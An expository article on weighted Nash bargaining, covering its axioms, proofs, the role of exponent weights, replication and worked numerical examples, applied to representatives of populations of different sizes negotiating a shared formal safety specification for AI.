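# Weighted Nash bargaining between representatives of populations of different sizes

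## Bargaining over a shared AI specification

Nash bargaining is a mathematical rule for choosing one agreement when the parties prefer different ones and all of them must consent. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) set out the original rule, which treats all parties alike. Later versions add weights, so one party's gains can count for more than another's. One obvious reason to give a party more weight is that it represents more people. For example, a delegate from a country of 1.4 billion people may bargain with a delegate from a country of 5 million, where either can refuse and any agreement binds both populations. Should the first delegate's gains count for more, and if so, by how much?

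The question comes up wherever representatives negotiate, for instance over tariffs. It has recently come up for AI too, because some researchers want developers to prove that an AI system meets a formal safety standard, and someone has to decide what the standard includes.

### The guaranteed-safe approach

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research programmes that all aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. They think testing alone cannot supply this guarantee, because testers may miss a failure. They give the example of ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users got around within a day of release even though its developer had evaluated it for months.

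The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate. Ideally the certificate is a formal proof that the system always complies, but it may instead be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

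One example concerns machines that make DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. For each sequence, the system must establish that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

A guarantee of this kind depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably complies over n steps in the model will comply in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this probability is about 90 per cent. The guarantee depends just as much on the specification being right, but no such formula exists for that. If the bound in the DNA example is too loose, the proof will succeed even though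 the pathogen gets made.

For the purposes of bargaining, a specification is a formal statement of what an AI system must and must not do. A verifier can check the system's behaviour against it.

### Why the parties want one specification and disagree about it

Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason for governments or firms to write one AI specification together rather than each writing their own. A proof certificate lets parties who barely trust each other confirm that a system conforms to a specification all of them can inspect. The researchers compare this with nuclear treaties, which states could ratify in large part because each could verify what the others were doing. The benefit shrinks if each party uses its own specification, because a proof that a foreign system meets a foreign specification does little to reassure a government that considers that specification too weak.

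Verification, however, does not settle what the specification should contain. Deciding that is difficult partly because "harm" is a vague word, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, and people disagree about whether anyone was harmed in some edge cases. A formal specification has to classify each of those cases as either harm or not harm.

Parties who agreed on every definition could still differ over how much risk to accept. The specification in a guaranteed-safe system is supposed to encode "societal risk criteria", which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. In the nuclear and aviation industries, such criteria often take the form of a curve that limits how often accidents with a given number of deaths may occur. The mathematics of verification does not determine where the curve should lie. The disadvantages of caution also vary from place to place.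 A health service with few doctors might want a diagnostic system to act alone in cases where a better-staffed service would insist on a doctor's signature.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries. It calls human disagreement about how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but that phrase is stronger than its argument. It also says that institutions routinely manage disagreements through procedures that people accept, such as voting, and recommends work on similar procedures for AI. Bargaining is one such procedure, and it suits cases where the parties can walk away.

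At least one public funder has asked for this work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original plan was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that use a world model and a specification to keep other AI systems within safe limits. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA offered £3.4 million to teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences, and listed "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the open problems for them to work on. The teams were to find mechanisms that could handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences.

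Nora Ammann, the programme's director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that ARIA has since moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, has made cybersecurity its first field of application, and now considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely. The programme runs to the end of 2027. ARIA's programme page *Safeguarded AI* now lists the 2024 call as archived, but Ammann still names bargaining solutions as a way to combine stakeholders' preferences.

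### The bargaining problem

To apply bargaining theory, an analyst first has to turn a negotiation into numbers. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes how. The analyst lists every possible agreement, works out what happens if the talks fail, and finds out how much each party values each of these outcomes. The analyst expresses these values as utilities, which are numbers that represent a party's preferences, including its preferences over gambles. The analyst then discards the agreements and keeps only the utilities.

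The remaining parts of the bargaining problem are the feasible set and the disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities, one for each party, that some agreement would produce. The disagreement point is the combination they get without an agreement. All parties must consent to reach a point in the feasible set, but any one of them can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. Theorists usually assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points also lies within it. This holds if the parties can agree to decide between two agreements by a lottery, such as a coin toss.

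A party's gain is its utility from an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the utilities of n parties under some agreement and d₁, d₂, …, dₙ for their utilities without one. The Nash product is then

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

and the symmetric Nash solution is the feasible agreement that makes this product as large as possible, among those that leave no party worse off than disagreement. The product falls to zero if any party gains nothing. When the gains add up to a fixed total, the product is largest where they are equal.

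Why a product, when one could add the gains up, or look only at the smallest? Nash did not start from the product. He started from properties that a reasonable solution ought to have and showed that they leave no other choice. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them, there are four:

1. Pareto optimality: the parties never settle for an agreement if another would make one of them better off and none of them worse off.
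2. Symmetry: if the parties' positions in the problem are completely interchangeable, they all end up with the same utility.
3. Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
4. Contraction independence: if some possible agreements drop out but the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

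The proof for two parties starts from the agreement with the largest product of gains. By scale invariance, both parties' utilities can be rescaled so that each gains exactly 1 there. No feasible pair of gains can then sum to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make every point between it and (1, 1) feasible, and the points close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line where the gains sum to 2, so it fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on that line. In this larger problem, the solution must have equal gains by symmetry and lie on that side by Pareto optimality, so it must be (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, it is the solution there too, by contraction independence.

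The fourth axiom is the most disputed, and Kıbrıs traces the rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to that dispute. Under that solution, each party's best possible outcome affects the result even when nobody chooses it.

All four axioms carry over to more than two parties. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, adds that no model of many-party bargaining as a game of individual moves has become standard. Nash meant the solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would expect to get. Kıbrıs also interprets it as a recommendation of the sort an arbitrator might make. With four parties, the solution is easier to defend as a recommendation than as a prediction, since the axioms can justify a recommendation without any account of who makes which offer when.

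### Four representatives and one number

Suppose four representatives negotiate one clause of a specification. The clause sets a strictness level s between 0 and 1, which is the share of contested situations in which an AI system must stop for human approval.

| Party | Constituency | Gain from an agreement on s |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,400 million people | s |
| Q | 340 million people | 1 − s |
| R | 60 million people | s |
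| S | 5 million people | 1 − s |

A constituency is the population a representative bargains for. P and R want the system to stop more often, and Q and S want it to stop less often. If the talks fail, there is no shared specification and all four gain 0. Every level strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore better for all four than no agreement, and they disagree only about which level to pick.

The set-up resembles an example in Kıbrıs, where the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The candidate's payoff is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. Doubling the Union's payoff to 2(1 − t) leaves the tariff at one half because the solution is scale invariant. Changing the candidate's payoff to √t, which makes the candidate more averse to risk, lowers the tariff to one third. The result in the four-party example therefore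 depends on the assumption that gains are linear, meaning that each further step in strictness matters as much to a party as the one before.

With four parties the Nash product is

s × (1 − s) × s × (1 − s) = s²(1 − s)².

The product s²(1 − s)² equals 0.0256 at s = 0.8 and 0.0576 at s = 0.6. It reaches its maximum of 0.0625 at s = 0.5, where each representative gains 0.5. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero confirms this, since 2/s = 2/(1 − s) gives s = 0.5.

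The same answer follows without the product. Swapping P with Q and R with S leaves the set of possible gains unchanged. A rule whose outcome doesn't depend on the parties' names, a property Kıbrıs calls anonymity, must therefore give P and Q the same gain. P gains s and Q gains 1 − s, so s must be 0.5.

None of these calculations used the population column. P and R together represent 1,460 million people, about 81 per cent of the total, and Q and S represent 345 million. If P and S exchanged populations, the solution would still be 0.5. Measuring P's utility in larger units because it represents more people would not change the solution either, because the solution is scale invariant. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point, so any two negotiations that share both have the same solution, however else they differ. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to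 cooperative game theory on this point.

A citizen of P might also object, because the 5 million people in S have as much influence on the result as the 1,400 million in P, or 280 times as much per person. If all 1,805 million people had voted directly, each for the side their representative takes, the majority would have chosen s = 1. But at s = 1 the representatives of Q and S gain nothing and have no reason to sign, and without their signatures there is no shared specification. A vote among the four representatives would end in a tie.

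Nash's own interpretation of symmetry offers the citizen little help. He took it to express equal bargaining skill, and a delegate from a large country need not be a more skilful negotiator than one from a small country. He listed trade between two nations among the situations his theory was meant to cover, but his model treats each nation as a single individual with one set of preferences and leaves out its population. Anyone who thinks population should matter has to add it to the model. The standard way is to drop symmetry, keep the other three axioms and raise each party's gain to a power that serves as its weight.

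## The weighted Nash solution and what its weights do

Write wᵢ for the weight of party i. The weighted Nash solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

among those that leave no party worse off than disagreement. The weights are positive and sum to one. Brangewitz and Gamp (2011), in *Inner Core, Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions and Competitive Payoffs*, give this definition for any number of parties and treat the symmetric solution as the case in which every weight equals 1/n. If the feasible set is convex, exactly one combination of gains reaches the maximum.

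Only the ratios between the weights matter. Doubling every exponent squares the product, and the agreement with the largest product also has the largest square. The weights can therefore be scaled to sum to one, which leaves n − 1 of them to choose when there are n parties. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) and Kıbrıs both interpret the weights as the parties' bargaining power. The mathematics doesn't depend on that interpretation, so a weight could also stand for population or anything else that someone thinks should count.

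Take the four representatives who have to agree on a strictness level s, where P and R gain s and Q and S gain 1 − s. Suppose P has a weight of 0.4, Q 0.3, R 0.2 and S 0.1. The weighted product is then

s^0.4 × (1 − s)^0.3 × s^0.2 × (1 − s)^0.1 = s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4,

which is largest at s = 0.6. For any weights, the solution to this problem is the combined weight of P and R. R gains exactly as much as P with half the weight, because no strictness level is better for one of them and worse for the other. No set of positive weights leads to s = 1, the majority's choice in a direct vote, because the product is zero there.

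### A weight is an exponent, not a multiplier

A planner who adds up utilities can count a party double by multiplying its utility by two. Doing this in a Nash product doesn't change which outcome maximises the product. Suppose A and B divide one unit of something, so that A gains t and B gains 1 − t. The table compares four quantities that an arbitrator might maximise, with gains in the original units.

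| Quantity to maximise | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| t × (1 − t) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2t × (1 − t) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| t² × (1 − t) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2t + (1 − t) | 1 | 0 |

The second row illustrates scale invariance. If A's gains are all c times as large, A's term in the weighted product becomes c^w times as large at every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product. The third row shows that an exponent does change which agreement that is.

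The exponent's effect is clearer in logarithms. If gᵢ is party i's gain, maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising w₁ ln g₁ + w₂ ln g₂ + … + wₙ ln gₙ, and a small change in ln gᵢ is a percentage change in gᵢ. If A's weight is twice B's, a change that raises A's gain by 1 per cent increases the product as long as it lowers B's gain by less than about 2 per cent. The weights therefore set the rate at which percentage changes in one party's gain trade off against percentage changes in another's. A party with a small weight always keeps something, because as its gain approaches zero, each further concession takes a larger percentage of what it has left.

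Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, mention two ways to interpret scale invariance. One is that the units of utility are arbitrary, which is hard to deny if utilities only represent a party's preferences over gambles. The other, which is much more contestable, is that the agreement should not depend on how intensely the parties feel. This second interpretation matters for any proposal to give more weight to parties with more at stake.

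### What the axioms fix and what they leave open

Harsanyi and Selten (1972) introduced the weighted family in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, which extends Nash's theory to bargainers who lack information about each other. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) characterised all two-party solutions that satisfy Nash's axioms except symmetry, and showed that they also arise from the symmetric solution when each party is replaced by identical copies of itself.

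The argument for this characterisation depends on an inequality, which Brangewitz and Gamp prove for n parties. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the gains at the weighted solution and x₁, …, xₙ the gains at any other feasible agreement. If the feasible set is convex, then

w₁x₁/a₁ + w₂x₂/a₂ + … + wₙxₙ/aₙ ≤ 1.

In words, if we divide each party's gain at the other agreement by its gain at the solution, the weighted average of these ratios is at most one.

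To prove it, we move a small step from the solution towards the other agreement. Convexity makes every point along the way feasible. At the start of the step, the logarithm of the weighted product changes at the rate w₁(x₁ − a₁)/a₁ + … + wₙ(xₙ − aₙ)/aₙ. This rate cannot be positive, because the product is already at its maximum. Since the weights sum to one, rearranging gives the inequality.

Consider a benchmark problem in which the parties divide one unit, so any gains summing to at most 1 are feasible. Suppose a solution satisfying scale invariance and contraction independence gives the parties w₁, …, wₙ in this problem, all positive. Take any other convex problem, let a be the point that maximises the product of the gains with these numbers as exponents, and multiply each party's gains by wᵢ/aᵢ. The point a becomes (w₁, …, wₙ), and by the inequality the gains at every feasible point now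 sum to at most 1. The rescaled problem therefore fits inside the benchmark problem and contains its solution, so by contraction independence (w₁, …, wₙ) is also the solution of the rescaled problem. By scale invariance, a is then the solution of the original problem.

One split in one problem therefore determines the agreement in every other problem. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, state Kalai's theorem in this form, with the benchmark split as the parties' weights. In Nash's original theorem, symmetry serves only to make the benchmark split equal. The remaining axioms are as compatible with a split of 10/11 and 1/11 as with an equal split. They require consistency from one problem to the next but give no reason to prefer one set of weights.

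This consistency gives the theory its content, because some set of weights can justify almost any agreement in a single negotiation. Brangewitz and Gamp show how to find the weights. If every party gains from an agreement, and the agreement maximises some sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with positive coefficients, then it is also the weighted Nash solution when each party's weight is proportional to λᵢaᵢ. The weights can therefore predict or recommend an agreement only if the analyst fixes them before seeing it.

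Brangewitz and Gamp point out that dropping symmetry also allows solutions based on "weighted hierarchies", although Kıbrıs describes the weighted solutions as the only ones that satisfy Nash's other three axioms. The simplest is a dictatorship with a tie-break, in which A gets its best feasible outcome and B's preferences count only when several outcomes are equally good for A. This solution is Pareto optimal, scale invariant and contraction independent, but no positive weights produce it.

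Requiring every party to gain something from the agreement excludes such hierarchies. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that this requirement also makes the Pareto axiom unnecessary. Suppose the solution gives the parties gains z₁, …, zₙ, and another feasible agreement with gains t₁, …, tₙ is better for party 1 and no worse for anyone else. Multiplying each party's utilities by zᵢ/tᵢ, which is at most one, shrinks the feasible set. Since parties can always discard utility, the shrunken set lies inside the original one, and it contains z because the shrinking turns t into z. Contraction independence then implies that z is also the solution for the shrunken set. But scale invariance implies that party 1's gain there is z₁ × z₁/t₁, which is less than z₁ because z₁ is positive. This is a contradiction, so no such t exists.

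The weighted family therefore follows from just scale invariance, contraction independence and the requirement that everyone gain. That requirement is easy to accept when every representative has a veto.

Contraction independence is harder to accept. Most of the literature calls it independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash had some misgivings about it. Suppose P and Q negotiate alone with equal weights and settle on s = 0.5. A new law then forbids every level below 0.5. Q has lost every option it preferred to the agreement and P has lost none, yet contraction independence keeps the agreement at 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain. P's best gain is still 1 but Q's is now 0.5, so the agreement moves to s = 2/3.

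*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker axiom, which applies only between problems where all parties have the same maximum gain. The resulting solutions still maximise weighted products of the parties' gains, with each gain divided by that party's maximum. But the weights are calculated by an optimisation for each possible agreement, rather than being fixed in advance. In the extreme case of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, all the weight goes to the party with the smallest fraction of its maximum. Nakamura also assumes that the parties are interchangeable, so differences in their weights don't reflect facts such as population.

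The objection that contraction independence ignores shifts in bargaining power is serious if the weights are supposed to predict who will get their way. Nakamura accepts that the objection fails if there is already an agreed standard for comparing outcomes, and says that scale invariance then becomes the questionable axiom. A body that weights parties by population applies such a standard. It can defend contraction independence fairly easily, but it needs to explain why the size of people's gains should make no difference.

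### The share that a weight guarantees

The same inequality gives every party a guaranteed minimum. Let Mᵢ be the largest gain that party i could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. Put the gains from that agreement into the inequality. The other parties' terms are all zero or positive, so party i's own term, wᵢMᵢ/aᵢ, is at most 1. Therefore

aᵢ ≥ wᵢ × Mᵢ.

A party with a weight of 0.1 gets at least a tenth of its largest possible gain, however many other parties there are and whatever they want. A party can get much more than this minimum. With the weights above, P is guaranteed 0.4 but gains 0.6 because R wants the same thing. S is guaranteed 0.1 but gains 0.4 because it wants the same thing as Q.

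Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, show that for two parties this guarantee needs only one more axiom, contraction independence, to define the solution. They imagine a lottery that makes party A a dictator with probability w and party B with probability 1 − w. The winner takes its largest possible gain and leaves the other party at its disagreement utility, so A's expected gain is w times its maximum and B's is 1 − w times its maximum. They prove that the weighted Nash solution with weights w and 1 − w is the only solution that satisfies contraction independence and is always at least as good for both parties as this lottery. Pareto optimality and scale invariance follow without separate axioms.

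In their proof, they draw a triangle around the feasible set. Let the weighted solution give A a gain of a and B a gain of b. The triangle's corners are the disagreement point, the point where A gains a/w and B gains nothing, and the point where B gains b/(1 − w) and A gains nothing. Two facts about the triangle complete the proof.

1. The triangle contains every feasible agreement that leaves neither party worse off than disagreement. For two parties, this is the inequality above.
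2. If the triangle itself were the feasible set, the lottery would give A an expected gain of w × a/w = a, and B an expected gain of b. The point (a, b) lies on the triangle's outer edge, where neither party can gain more unless the other gains less. An agreement at least as good as the lottery for both parties must therefore be (a, b).

The point (a, b) is the solution for the triangle and is feasible in the original problem, so by contraction independence it is also the solution to the original problem. The same argument works for n parties, with an n-dimensional simplex in place of the triangle.

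Anbarci and Sun point out that the earlier theorems, by Harsanyi and Selten and by Kalai, characterise the whole family of weighted solutions, and that none of their axioms refers to a particular weight. In this result, the lottery gives each weight a meaning, so a weight of 0.7 means that a party should do at least as well as if it had a 70 per cent chance of dictating the outcome. Rachmilevitch (2016), in *Weighted randomized dictatorship and the asymmetric Nash solution*, builds another characterisation around a similar axiom.

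The lottery may make the choice of weights easier to argue about, though it doesn't help anyone decide what they should be. People may well have an opinion on how often a country should get its way if a draw decided who dictates the outcome, while few have one on whether its gains should have an exponent of 0.3 or 0.4.

### How far the outcome moves

The effect of a change in weights depends on the shape of the frontier, the outer edge of the feasible set. The simplest frontier is a straight one, where the parties divide a fixed surplus. Each party's largest possible gain is then the whole surplus, so party i is guaranteed a gain of wᵢ × surplus. These guarantees add up to exactly the surplus, so each party ends up with dᵢ + wᵢ × surplus.

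Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, derives the same formula for two parties using calculus. Suppose A and B divide 10 units of money, and without an agreement A would have 2 and B would have 1. The surplus is 7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A gets 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 and B gets 1 + 0.4 × 7 = 3.8. If A would instead have 3 without an agreement, the surplus falls to 6 and A gets 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6. The weights divide only the surplus, so a party can get more even if its weight stays the same.

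On a curved frontier, a party's weight is usually different from its share. Danthine and Navarro (2010), in *How to Add Apples and Pears*, give an example in which B values money linearly, but A's utility is the square root of the amount it receives, like that of the risk-averse candidate country in the tariff example. Let the total be one unit, with nothing for either party if they disagree. For A to have utility t, it needs t² units of money, which leaves B with 1 − t². If A's weight is w, the quantity to maximise is

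t^w × (1 − t²)^(1 − w).

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives w/t = 2(1 − w)t/(1 − t²), so t² = w/(2 − w).

| A's weight | A's gain | B's gain | A's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 1/2 |
| 10/11 | 0.913 | 0.167 | 5/6 |

With equal weights A gets only a third of the money, and it needs twice B's weight to get half. This is because the weights set the rate at which percentage changes in A's utility trade off against percentage changes in B's. Because of the square root, a 1 per cent increase in A's money raises A's utility by only about half a per cent, while the same increase in B's money raises B's utility by 1 per cent.

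Danthine and Navarro show that the weights still divide a surplus if one measures it correctly. At the agreement for equal weights, A loses about 0.866 units of utility for each unit B gains from a small move along the frontier. At that rate, B's gain of 0.667 equals 0.577 in A's units. Adding A's own gain of 0.577 gives a joint surplus of about 1.155, of which A gets half. A's corner of the Anbarci–Sun triangle also lies at this total. But both the exchange rate and the total depend on the agreement, so nobody can use this rule to divide the surplus before knowing the solution.

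Both examples allow small adjustments. Negotiators often have to choose between a few complete drafts instead, and then the weights can behave quite differently. Suppose there are three drafts of a specification. The strict draft gives A and B gains of (0.9, 0.1), the moderate draft gives (0.5, 0.5) and the lenient draft gives (0.1, 0.9). The parties cannot use lotteries. The moderate draft has a weighted product of 0.5 whatever the weights are. The strict draft has a larger one only if

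0.9^w × 0.1^(1 − w) > 0.5,

which means that w must be greater than ln 5/ln 9, or about 0.73. By the same calculation, the lenient draft wins only if w is below about 0.27. For any weight in between, the parties adopt the moderate draft. Raising A's weight from 0.3 to 0.7 has no effect at all, while raising it from 0.73 to 0.74 takes A's gain from 0.5 to 0.9.

The guarantee also fails here. With a weight of 0.7, A should get at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, but the moderate draft gives it only 0.5. The proof requires a convex feasible set, and a set of three separate points is not convex. Lotteries would fix this. For example, the parties could adopt the strict draft with probability 3/4 and the lenient one with probability 1/4, which would give A an expected gain of 0.7.

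The parties might not accept such a lottery. Qin and colleagues warn that randomising can cause conflict once the parties know the result. A government that lost a draw over a safety specification, for example, could refuse to apply it. If the drafters want moderate changes in weight to have moderate effects, writing more intermediate drafts is probably more practical than drawing lots.

Without convexity there can also be more than one solution. Qin and colleagues give an example in which the frontier bends inwards at (0.3, 0.2), with straight lines running from there to (1, 0) and (0, 1). When A's weight is about 0.5609, two agreements tie for the largest product. One gives the parties gains of about (0.56, 0.13) and the other about (0.21, 0.44). Any small change in the weight breaks the tie, so a difference in the third decimal place could more than double A's gain.

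Some sets that are not convex still have a unique solution. Qin and colleagues prove for two parties that the solution is unique for every choice of positive weights if and only if the frontier is strictly concave once each gain is replaced by its logarithm. Their main example is two firms that have different production costs and cannot pay each other. The set of profits they can achieve is not convex, but it meets this condition.

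### When one party's weight rises

In all of these examples, a party whose weight increases gains at least as much as before. Gerchak derives this with calculus for two parties on a straight or outward-curving frontier. A more general argument works for any number of parties and for a menu of fixed drafts.

Raise party 1's exponent from p to a larger number q, and leave the other exponents alone. After scaling the exponents to sum to one, party 1's weight is larger and the others' weights have all fallen by the same proportion. Let a be the solution before the change and b the solution afterwards. Write G(a) and G(b) for the weighted product of the other parties' gains at each of them. Since a was the best agreement under the old exponents and b is the best under the new ones,

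a₁^p × G(a) ≥ b₁^p × G(b), and
b₁^q × G(b) ≥ a₁^q × G(a).

Multiplying the two inequalities side by side and cancelling G(a) × G(b), which is positive, gives a₁^p × b₁^q ≥ b₁^p × a₁^q, or (b₁/a₁)^(q − p) ≥ 1. Since q is greater than p, b₁ is at least as large as a₁, so party 1 has not lost.

The condition that the other weights fall in proportion is essential. If party 1's extra weight comes from only one of the others, party 1 can end up worse off. Suppose three parties choose between draft X, with gains of (1, 1, 0.4), and draft Y, with gains of (0.9, 0.4, 0.9). With equal weights X wins, because the product of its gains is 0.4 and Y's is 0.324. If half of party 2's weight moves to party 1, the weights become 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The weighted product is then about 0.74 for X and 0.79 for Y, so Y wins, and party 1's gain falls from 1 to 0.9 even though its weight has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

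This happens because parties 1 and 2 both prefer X, but party 2 has much more to lose from Y, so the same weight favors X more strongly when party 2 holds it than when party 1 does. Allowing lotteries between the drafts makes party 1's loss smaller, but its gain still falls from about 0.96 to about 0.93. Whether a delegation benefits from more weight can therefore depend on whose weight shrinks.

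For the same reason, a party can benefit when its own weight falls. Suppose three parties choose between an option with gains of (1, 1, 0) and one with gains of (0, 0, 1), and this time they can use lotteries. If they adopt the first option with probability r, parties 1 and 2 each have an expected gain of r and party 3 has an expected gain of 1 − r. The weighted product is r^(w₁ + w₂) × (1 − r)^w₃, which is largest when r = w₁ + w₂. With equal weights, party 2's expected gain is 2/3. Changing the weights to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 raises it to 3/4, even though party 2's weight falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Party 2 benefits because party 1 has the same interests and their combined weight rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

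The four representatives are in the same situation. With equal weights of 1/4, they settle on s = 0.5. Doubling P's exponent changes the weights to 0.4 for P and 0.2 for each of the others, which moves the agreement to s = 0.6. R's and S's weights both fall from 0.25 to 0.2, but R's gain rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while S's drops to 0.4. R should therefore support extra weight for P on this clause, although the same weights would work against R on a clause where P and R disagreed.

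## Integer weights as copies of a bargainer

Doubling P's exponent moves the four representatives' agreement from s = 0.5 to s = 0.6. Adding a second representative who wants exactly what P wants would have the same effect. The symmetric Nash solution for the five representatives would maximise s³(1 − s)², because P's factor appears twice, and this product is largest at s = 0.6.

Replication means replacing a party with several copies that have the same preferences. Kalai proved that for two parties, the weighted Nash solutions are exactly those that replication produces from the symmetric solution. William Thomson and Terje Lensberg, in *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989), restate the theorem and add "or limits of such replications". They add this because some weights, such as 1/√2, do not correspond to any whole numbers of copies.

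### From copies to weights and back

Two parties, A and B, bargain over a convex set of feasible gains (x, y). Replacing A with m copies and B with k copies gives a new problem with m + k bargainers. One agreement still binds everybody, so an agreement that would have given A a gain of x and B a gain of y now gives x to each copy of A and y to each copy of B. For each feasible pair (x, y) in the old problem, the new problem has one feasible point, (x, …, x, y, …, y).

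The proof must show that every choice of m and k gives a weighted solution, and that every weighted solution comes from copies or from a limit of them.

1. Every choice of m and k leads to a weighted solution. The symmetric solution of the new problem maximises the product of all m + k gains, which is x^m × y^k. Since only the ratio between the exponents matters, this is the weighted solution in which A has a weight of m/(m + k).
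2. Every rational weight comes from copies. If A's weight is a fraction p/q, then p copies of A and q − p copies of B produce it.
3. Every irrational weight is a limit. Let A's weight be w, and choose fractions that approach w. For 1/√2, which is about 0.7071, these could be 7/10, 71/100, 707/1000 and so on. Each fraction has its own solution, by step 2. Because the feasible set is closed and bounded, some sequence of these solutions converges to a feasible point b. Each solution has at least as large a product as any rival agreement, under its own weights. The product varies continuously with the weights and the gains, so b has at least as large a product as any rival under the weight w. Only one point has this property, so b is the weighted solution for w.

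As the number of copies of A grows without bound while there is only one B, B's weight approaches zero and the agreement approaches the dictatorship with a tie-break. No finite number of copies produces that outcome, because B always keeps some gain.

### Three copies against one

Suppose A is represented by three copies, each of which gains x, and B gains 1 − x. The symmetric product for the four bargainers is x³(1 − x). It equals 0.0625 at x = 0.5, 0.1029 at x = 0.7 and 0.1024 at x = 0.8. The maximum, about 0.1055, is at x = 0.75. Each copy of A then gains 0.75 and B gains 0.25, as if A and B had bargained alone with weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

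The rescaling in Nash's proof leads to the same answer. If we multiply the gain of each copy of A by 4/3 and B's gain by 4, this agreement gives each of the four bargainers a gain of 1, the equal split that symmetry selects. The split between the two parties is unequal because the four bargainers are treated equally and three of them want the same thing.

The argument works for any number of parties. If party i has mᵢ copies, its gain is raised to the power mᵢ in the Nash product, and its weight is mᵢ divided by the total number of copies. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, gives each party a positive whole number as its exponent and calls it the party's "clout" because, by Kalai's theorem, a party with a clout of 3 has the effect of three players. When P, Q, R and S have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they bargain like a group of ten, with four copies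 of P, three of Q, two of R and one of S. Six of the ten want more strictness and four want less, so they settle on s = 0.6.

Copies are mainly an aid to interpretation, and exponents are easier to compute with. Vazirani keeps the exponents because two-party problems have properties that larger ones lack. If the constraints are linear, for example, the solution for two parties always consists of rational numbers, and a standard linear-programming solver can find it. With three parties, the solution can be irrational.

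Copying a bargainer changes the outcome only if the copy adds weight instead of taking a share of the original's. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats moral theories as bargainers and weights each by the probability an undecided person gives it. Because x^α × x^β = x^(α + β), a theory with a weight of 0.6 has the same effect as two identical copies with 0.3 each. The paper calls this property "clone independence". A rule that follows the most probable theory lacks it, because a rival with a probability of 0.4 would lose to the single theory but beat both of its copies.

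In Kalai's replication, by contrast, each copy has the same weight as every other bargainer, so adding copies raises their side's total weight. Both results follow from the same arithmetic. The designers of a negotiation choose between them when they decide whether a delegation of two people gets two units of weight or one, which also determines whether a party can gain by splitting.

### Shared and divided payoffs

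Kalai's copies of a bargainer all receive the same payoff. An AI specification works the same way for the citizens of one country. If it requires human approval in 60 per cent of contested situations, every citizen gets that protection in full. But if an agreement pays the country £100 million, its citizens have to divide the money.

*Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (Thomson, 1986) examines copies that divide a payoff. If A would have gained x, A's copies can split x among themselves in any proportions. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, call replication "conflictual" when copies divide a payoff and so compete with each other, and "non-conflictual" when copies share a payoff rather than divide it and so have no reason to compete. They extend both concepts to games in which smaller groups can also reach their own agreements.

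A review of Thomson's paper describes Kalai's version as adequate only for "state-controlled economies", because it restricts the copies' behaviour so much. This restriction is realistic for a binding specification, because no citizen can sell half of their protection to someone else.

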